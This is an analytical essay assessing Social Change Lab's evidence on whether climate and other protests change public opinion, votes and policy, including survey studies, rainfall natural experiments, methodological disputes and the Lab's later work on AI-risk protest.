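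Ozden used Paul Burstein's 2003 review of 30 studies to connect public opinion to policy. Public opinion had a statistically significant link with policy in 75% of the analyses, but it made a substantial difference in only 35%. Most of the data came from the United States before 1990. More recently, the Climate Emergency Fund has cited work by Burgess and colleagues showing that views on climate change strongly predicted how Americans voted in 2020, especially independents. These findings are reasons to try to influence public opinion, but they don't show whether protest does so.

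### The surveys of April 2022

Soon after founding Social Change Lab, Ozden tested for backlash during real protests. Just Stop Oil began blockading refineries and oil depots on 1 April 2022, and XR protested in the same weeks. YouGov ran three surveys for Social Change Lab, each of about 2,000 people, on 29 March, 9 April and 19 April.

Support for Just Stop Oil's policy goals barely changed, from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale. The questions did not mention the group, so they measured support for the policies themselves. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of 0.03 standard deviations to a rise of 0.10. This interval is far more reassuring than Bugden's result for Republicans, because it makes a sizeable fall by 19 April unlikely. Concern about climate change did not shift significantly either.

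The share of people willing to take some form of climate action rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, the one encouraging result. But testing several outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. After correcting for this, Social Change Lab got a p-value of 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and presented the result as weak evidence. It equated the 2.6-point rise with 1.7 million people, but that figure seems to include children and would be about 1.4 million for adults alone.

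People became more willing to talk about the environment, contact their MP or attend a legal march, but not significantly more willing to volunteer, donate or take part in civil disobedience. The surveys did not check whether anyone followed through. A major UN climate report and a new British energy strategy also came out between the first two surveys, though part of the rise came after 9 April, a period in which Social Change Lab knew of no other major climate event.

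These protests were a weak test of both the benefits and the risks of protest because they drew little attention. The war in Ukraine dominated the news, and searches for Just Stop Oil peaked at 3% of the highest level for Extinction Rebellion (XR). By the last survey, 38% of people had heard nothing about the protests. A campaign that angered more people might have produced a backlash that this one did not.

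One reader suggested that a few days might be too soon for a backlash to appear. Social Change Lab replied that some sign of one should have appeared while the disruption was at its height, but accepted that its surveys would have missed a backlash that developed weeks later.

### Whether bias could hide a backlash

Jacob, another commenter, thought the surveys were open to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a person look good. A protest signals that part of society thinks climate action is important, so people might feel more pressure to sound green after the protests than before, which could hide a real fall in support.

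Ozden answered that any bias should have been about the same in all three surveys, since each drew a fresh sample. He added that only 18% of respondents supported the protests, so social pressure was more likely to push answers the other way. Jacob replied that people who disapprove of a protest can still feel they ought to support climate action.

Jacob's argument is stronger. Ozden had told Henry that people could dislike XR and still support its cause. By the same reasoning, an 18% approval rating for the protests is weak evidence of how people want to appear when asked about climate policy.

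Still, I doubt this bias hid much loss of support. To do so, it would have had to grow by about the same amount within three weeks. People also have less reason to impress anyone in an online poll than when talking to an interviewer. The surveys are decent evidence against a large, immediate backlash, and Ozden gave them little weight in his wider conclusions. After their exchange, Jacob trusted parts of the research somewhat more but still thought its conclusions were overconfident.

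### Just Stop Oil and the moderates

Social Change Lab ran a better-designed survey in November 2022, when Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. This time YouGov questioned the same people before and after, and 1,415 completed both surveys. The researchers looked for a "radical flank effect", in which a radical group changes how people feel about more moderate groups, in this case Friends of the Earth.

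Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) reported a positive effect in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, published in *Nature Sustainability*. Ozden was one of the four authors. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more. Overall support for the group rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

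Most of that rise probably had other causes. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil increased by only 0.21 points. If the study's coefficients use the same scale, this would explain about a third of the average increase in support for Friends of the Earth. COP27, that year's UN climate conference, began during the week of the protests and could easily explain much of the rest. Social Change Lab acknowledged that COP27 might have raised support overall, but argued that it could not explain why support for Friends of the Earth was linked to awareness of Just Stop Oil.

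That argument is somewhat persuasive, but nobody randomly assigned people to hear about the protests. Someone who started following environmental news that fortnight could have learned more about Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth without one causing the other. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which may have made Friends of the Earth look more reasonable by contrast. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment that found no such benefit for a moderate group.

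Support for climate policies rose over the fortnight, which Social Change Lab attributed largely to COP27. But it did not rise more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more, and the estimated association was slightly negative (p = 0.19). There were also signs of polarisation. Among people who identified little with Friends of the Earth, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with lower support for climate policy, while the reverse was true among those who identified with it strongly. This pattern was clear in people's overall levels of awareness and support, but not in the changes over the fortnight.

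A gain for moderate groups is useful to a funder only if those groups can turn it into policy. The M25 study provides some evidence that moderate groups gained, but no evidence that this led to policy change.

Berglund and colleagues followed Just Stop Oil over its three-year campaign, which helps address the worry about a delayed backlash. They found that the campaign did not increase support for fossil fuel exploration or reduce concern about climate change. It forced politicians to discuss new oil and gas licences, although newspapers wrote more about crime and disorder than about the climate. In March 2025, the group announced an end to its disruptive protests and said it had won its demand.

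The researchers were less sure about Just Stop Oil's effect on support for the climate movement and on repression. In July 2024, a court sentenced five of its activists to between four and five years in prison. Britain's restrictions on protest had several causes, but a group that provokes tougher laws makes protest riskier for every other movement. An opinion poll about net zero would not measure that added risk.

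### What rain can reveal about protest

Protests are often largest where a cause is already popular, so simply comparing places can't show whether protest changed anyone's mind. Researchers therefore compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with places that stayed dry, because rain keeps some people at home for reasons unrelated to politics. They measure how far the rain departed from normal for that place and date, since usually rainy places like Seattle may differ in other ways from usually dry ones like Phoenix.

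Researchers can check the method with placebo tests, which repeat the analysis using rain on days without a protest. If rain on those days predicts votes just as well, something other than the protest probably explains the correlation.

In 2025, Michael Dickens reviewed five natural experiments on protest, most of which used rain as a source of random variation in turnout. He disclosed that in 2024 he had donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests for a pause in AI development, and that he would prefer to find that protests work. He left out laboratory experiments and ordinary correlational studies, which makes his review the most demanding test of Social Change Lab's conclusions so far.

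The Tea Party study is probably the best of the five. Madestam and colleagues looked at the conservative rallies of 15 April 2009 and found that rain that day reduced the Republican vote in the 2010 midterms (Dickens gives the year as 2012) by about 1% of the population. Rain on 627 other dates almost never had as large an effect. The Democratic vote did not rise where the Republican vote fell, which suggests that the rallies got supporters to vote rather than converting opponents.

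Hungerman and Moorthy studied the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970. Places with more rain that day had less support for environmental spending years later and more birth defects in the 1980s. Rain on other days did not predict either. The result for birth defects is statistically very strong, but the pathway is unclear because only one of the five pollutants the researchers examined changed significantly. The effect on attitudes was weak except among people who were under 20.

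Larreboure and González found that rain did not predict turnout at the 2017 Women's March, so they used an algorithm to choose a combination of weather measures that did. They concluded that the march had increased the vote for female candidates. Dickens saw no obvious flaw in the method but trusted it less, because errors are harder to spot in a more complicated method.

Klein Teeselink and Melios found that the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests raised the Democratic vote, but six of the nine placebo periods they tested also gave significant results. One began on 29 April, almost a month before the police killed George Floyd. The researchers suggested this was because wet weeks tend to follow wet weeks. Dickens wasn't convinced and left the study out of his main calculations.

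Klein Teeselink and Melios have since published *Weather to protest* in *Political Behavior*, and that version also compares how votes changed over time in places with more and less protest. It still finds Democratic gains, after an initial conservative backlash. The second method makes the result more believable, but it can't fix the rain analysis, and it assumes that votes in these places would have changed in the same way without the protests. The backlash came first in this study, whereas Social Change Lab's reader feared a delayed one.

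Omar Wasow's study of the 1960s contains the clearest evidence that protest can do harm. Using rainfall as a natural experiment, he found that violent protests reduced the Democratic vote among white voters by about 5.6 percentage points. He also found that nonviolent protests helped the Democrats, but that finding relies on comparing similar counties. Social Change Lab wrote that this design could "mimic an experiment", but Dickens rightly objected that the counties with protests might already have been moving towards the Democrats.

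Wasow's result supports Ozden's refusal to fund violent groups. That refusal doesn't remove the risk of violence, because a funder can't control everyone who turns up to a nonviolent organisation's protests.

### How far the natural experiments go

Dickens put the chance that protests work in certain contexts at 90%, which seems fair for such a modest claim. His estimate of how well they work is much less certain. It implies that if another 1% of the population protests, the vote share of the side they support rises by about 12 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.

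This figure combines only the Tea Party and Women's March studies. The Women's March study, which Dickens rated as lower quality, gets about three-quarters of the weight. When he added two imaginary studies that found no effect, to allow for unpublished ones, the estimate fell to about 6 and was no longer statistically significant. He also calculated a near-zero chance that a nonviolent protest would backfire, but warned against taking it too seriously. We can't estimate how often protests fail from two that succeeded.

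He concluded that Social Change Lab's main findings were well supported, but that it had too readily treated correlations as causes. It had also given the Black Lives Matter effect as 5.6 percentage points, while the current version of the paper has 3.3, though an earlier draft may explain the difference. He thought "medium" might describe its most confident findings better than "strong". I agree, mainly because so few of the studies can separate cause from effect.

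The rain method is also poorly suited to detecting a national backlash. If television coverage turned people against a protest everywhere, support would fall in rainy and dry counties alike, and comparing them would not reveal the drop. The method could miss a national gain for the same reason. Reny and Newman found that racial attitudes became more liberal across the United States after Floyd's death, but no more so in areas with more Black Lives Matter protests.

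All five natural experiments also concern large, nationwide American protests, mostly for causes that already had millions of supporters. Ozden wanted to fund groups less than a year or two old, perhaps on issues that few people had thought about. Nobody has measured how such a group's protests affect votes, and a small group's effect would probably be too small to detect in a study that uses rainfall.

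## How the argument shaped Social Change Lab's work

Ozden's most concrete request in 2021 was for money to pay two people to study protest for a year. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects meant to strengthen the EA community, gave him about five months of funding. He hired Sam Glover, a recent master's graduate in democracy and comparative politics, and in March 2022 they introduced Social Change Lab on the Forum. They admitted that neither was an academic, and said they would stop when the grant ran out if the work had not proved useful.

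Commenters on the 2021 post had asked for a proper literature review, for cases in which protest had backfired, and for a way to tell in advance which movements would succeed. The Lab took up all three requests, reviewing more than 60 studies on what protest achieves and what makes it succeed, and planning the April 2022 surveys partly to look for backlash. Its list of open questions also included the reputational risk to funders, which Henry had raised, and whether a lack of money really holds protest groups back, which Ozden's case for neglectedness had largely assumed.

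The Lab also asked grantmakers at eight EA institutions what evidence they would find useful, and their answers varied considerably. Those who funded animal welfare tended to want case studies, because academics had paid little attention to animal advocacy.

### The 2022 report

In August 2022, the Lab published its main report on the outcomes of protest. Two people had worked on it for about six months, at most half the time Ozden had asked for. They combined the literature review and surveys with interviews of academics and policymakers, and a case study of XR that included the revised cost estimate. They focused on movements with at least 1,000 active participants in North America and Western Europe. The Lab acknowledged that these movements were unusually influential.

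According to published studies cited in the report, protest had shifted votes by about 1–6 percentage points across four movements, and public opinion by 2–10%. A year after most of the Black Lives Matter protests, interest in the ideas they had promoted was still up to ten times its earlier level. The academics the Lab interviewed said politicians can treat a large protest as a credible sign of what the public thinks.

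The evidence on policy was more mixed. Some policymakers told the Lab that most protest movements have little impact, but they also named a few that had significantly changed British policy, mainly on climate and animal welfare. Politicians may not like to admit that protests influenced them, so the interviews could understate the effect. The Lab was only 40–60% confident in its answer on policy, the outcome most funders ultimately pay for.

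The Lab concluded that most protest movements achieve little, but that a small share might achieve enough to justify funding a portfolio of them. It thought the most effective movements were at least ten times as cost-effective as the median one. If Extinction Rebellion is among the best and is 7 times as cost-effective as the Clean Air Task Force, the median movement is at most 0.7 times as cost-effective as the Task Force. So the value of a portfolio depends on how often a funder would back one of the best movements, which the Lab left for later work.

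One reader worried that police had pulled back from some neighbourhoods after Black Lives Matter protests and that murders had risen as a result, a possible harm the report had not measured. Another replied that this would be a side effect rather than a backfire, since less policing was more or less what the protesters wanted. That distinction is correct, but anyone trying to do the most good should count any additional murders either way.

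### The dispute over its methods

Jacob, who had criticised the surveys, also objected to how the report graded evidence. The Lab called the evidence for a claim "low" if up to two sound studies supported it, "medium" if three to six did and "strong" if seven or more did. Jacob pointed out that if researchers ran 1,000 studies of something useless, about 50 would show a significant effect by chance, and the Lab's rule would call that strong evidence.

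Ozden replied that the report should have referred to the percentage of studies supporting a claim. He said the Lab had looked for evidence on both sides and had not left out any study for finding no effect. But the ratings do seem to be based on a count of studies. Of five studies on voting, four found significant positive effects and the fifth found them only in some contexts. By percentage, that would be strong evidence, but the first version of the Lab's table, in March, rated it as medium.

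Ozden argued more convincingly that the literature was far too small for Jacob's scenario. He calculated the probability of getting five positive results out of five by chance as 0.05 to the fifth power, which he gave as 0.0003%. The correct figure is about 0.00003%, so the error made his case look weaker than it was.

The calculation assumes that the studies are independent, that each had a 5% chance of a false positive, and that no null results went unpublished. Publication bias alone probably can't explain the results, because it would take about 100 studies of a useless intervention to produce five false positives, and researchers are unlikely to have abandoned 95 studies this laborious. Counting the mixed study as positive is a bigger problem, because someone who tests ten separate subgroups has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant effect where none exists.

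The 5% is the weakest assumption, because it holds only if a study's method is sound. The Black Lives Matter study that the Lab cited failed two-thirds of its placebo tests. If all five studies were that unreliable, they would all come out positive about 13% of the time. Surely some are more reliable than that, and Ozden was right that luck is a poor explanation, but his calculation can't rule out a bias in the methods.

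Jacob also objected that by choosing "unusually influential" movements, the Lab had selected on the outcome it was trying to measure. Ozden answered that academics mostly study large, famous movements and that almost no research exists on small protests. This means the Lab wasn't hiding failures, but also that a funder can't expect a new group to shift votes by 1–6 points.

Their last disagreement was about the report's confidence scale, which ran from 0 to 100% and labelled the bottom "highly uncertain". Jacob noted that someone who is 1% confident that protest has a large effect is nearly certain that it doesn't. Ozden explained that the percentage was the chance that the Lab had picked the right answer out of five, and said that other readers had understood it. A blind guess would then be right 20% of the time, so the Lab's 40–60% confidence on policy is only two to three times better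 than chance. Jacob suggested giving ordinary ranges instead, such as 90% confidence that protest shifts voting by 1 to 8 points. These would have been more useful, because a funder could put them directly into a cost-effectiveness model.

The exchange only partly persuaded Jacob, and Ozden offered to pay for a more thorough review. He also said he expected the report to change readers' views only slightly or moderately, a much more cautious position than the one he took in his article for philanthropists earlier that year.

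### What changed in the advice

Vasco, another reader, noticed that Ozden had elsewhere called new climate groups "potentially not useful", while the report described climate as well suited to protest. Ozden said he had changed his mind somewhat. Concern about climate change was already high in Britain, so he thought disruptive protest to raise awareness was less useful there than three or four years earlier. He saw more value in campaigns with specific policy demands, such as Just Stop Oil or the campaigns against the Cambo and Jackdaw fossil fuel projects, and in climate protest in countries where concern was lower. He was unsure whether he would start another British climate group even if it took no effort.

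This is a significant concession, because Ozden credited XR's results largely to a surge in public concern that a new British climate group could not easily repeat. Even if the estimate for XR was right, it is therefore a poor guide to what such a group would achieve.

Social Change Lab's work on success factors was meant to help funders choose. In *What makes a protest movement successful*, Ozden and Glover found the most evidence for nonviolent tactics and large numbers, and weaker evidence for diverse participants and a nonviolent radical flank. They found very little evidence that having committed protesters who turn up regularly helps. Climate Advocacy Lab's *What determines the success of movements today* adds a favourable context to Social Change Lab's main factors, including existing public opinion, media reaction, support from elites and luck.

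In 2023 the Lab worked with Apollo Surveys, which polls academics, to ask 120 experts the same question. According to Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), the experts ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor, above media coverage and ambitious goals. About 69% thought disruption could be effective for issues that already had high awareness and support. They most often blamed failure on infighting, followed by a lack of clear political objectives. These are informed opinions, but the experts presumably drew on much the same small literature as the Lab.

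Only some of this helps a funder who wants to back a group before it launches. The funder can't know in advance how large the protests will be or whether the group will be lucky. They can check whether the founders are committed to nonviolence, have a clear demand and have a way to settle disputes. They can also check whether the public is already sympathetic, but this criterion counts against some of the causes Ozden found most neglected. An issue that few people have thought about may have no protest movement because the conditions for one are poor.

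### The Lab after Ozden

Ozden no longer runs Social Change Lab. He advises it and makes grants for the philanthropic funder Mobius. Markus Ostarek directs the Lab's research, and its director is a former head of policy and advocacy at Oxfam. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a pitch on the charitable funding site Manifund, the director reported raising about $240,000 over the previous 12 months. The listed funders included the Climate Emergency Fund and several British trusts, but not the EA Infrastructure Fund.

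The Lab has kept trying to reach donors. It published a guide for philanthropists in May 2023, according to *Social Change Lab*, a profile by InfluenceWatch, a site critical of left-wing groups. The profile also credits the Lab with showing that disruptive groups are more effective than large research and advocacy nonprofits. That claim is too strong, since the 2022 report's only basis for such a comparison was the shaky XR estimate.

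In the pitch, the director said the Lab had influenced "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in funding decisions but did not name the decisions. If that is the total, it may be no more than the Lab costs to run for a few years. The research would then have to make those grants much better, or help movements directly, to justify its cost. The sum is consistent with Ozden's original advice against moving millions into protest.

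The Lab's methods have improved since 2022. For *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,493 British adults to read either one of five kinds of argument for protest rights or an unrelated text. They registered the design in advance, used more than 30 texts for each kind of argument, and recorded whether people clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP. These methods largely address the criticisms of the 2022 surveys.

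Telling people that protest works was the only approach that changed what they did, raising click-throughs by 2 percentage points, but it had the smallest effect on attitudes. Warnings that protest rights were under threat improved attitudes but did not make people more willing to act. If attitudes can improve without people becoming more willing to act, the opinion polls that the Lab relied on in 2022 may be weak evidence of whether a protest brings in new activists.

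Ostarek and colleagues advise campaigners to lead with concrete examples of protests that succeeded. This may well be good advice, but selecting successes is also what made Ozden's historical argument unreliable. Ozden set out to learn whether protest was a better use of money than the best charities, whereas much of the Lab's recent work is about how campaigners can get more people to act. A donor can't use that work to compare protest with those charities without also knowing what the extra action achieves.

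### Protest about AI

Ozden's 2021 post only tentatively suggested the risks of artificial intelligence as a cause for protest. The Lab has since studied the subject, though Ozden was not an author of its main report. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, described a small civil society response, split between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. They noted that civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding. Like the comparison between XR and Greenpeace, this figure is weak evidence of neglect, because advocacy needs far less money than an industry does.

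In *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025), the Lab wrote that a movement needs shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunity. It thought AI lacked most of these in June 2025, when people were more infatuated with the technology than afraid of it.

In March 2026 the Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults to see which harms from AI would move people to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an EA Forum post by a tech founder, reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the Lab's index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The scores appear to be relative to the highest one, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports a separate finding by the Lab that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people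 see AI as a threat. So the harm that most frightens people may differ from the one that most moves them to act, much as attitudes and action diverged in the trial on protest rights.

Transformer covered a February 2026 march past AI companies' London offices. A co-founder of XR also helped found Pull the Plug, one of the organising groups. About 300 people attended at the peak, less than a third as many as at XR's first action. That is also well below the Lab's 2022 threshold of 1,000 active participants, so its findings on votes and opinion don't cover protests of this size.
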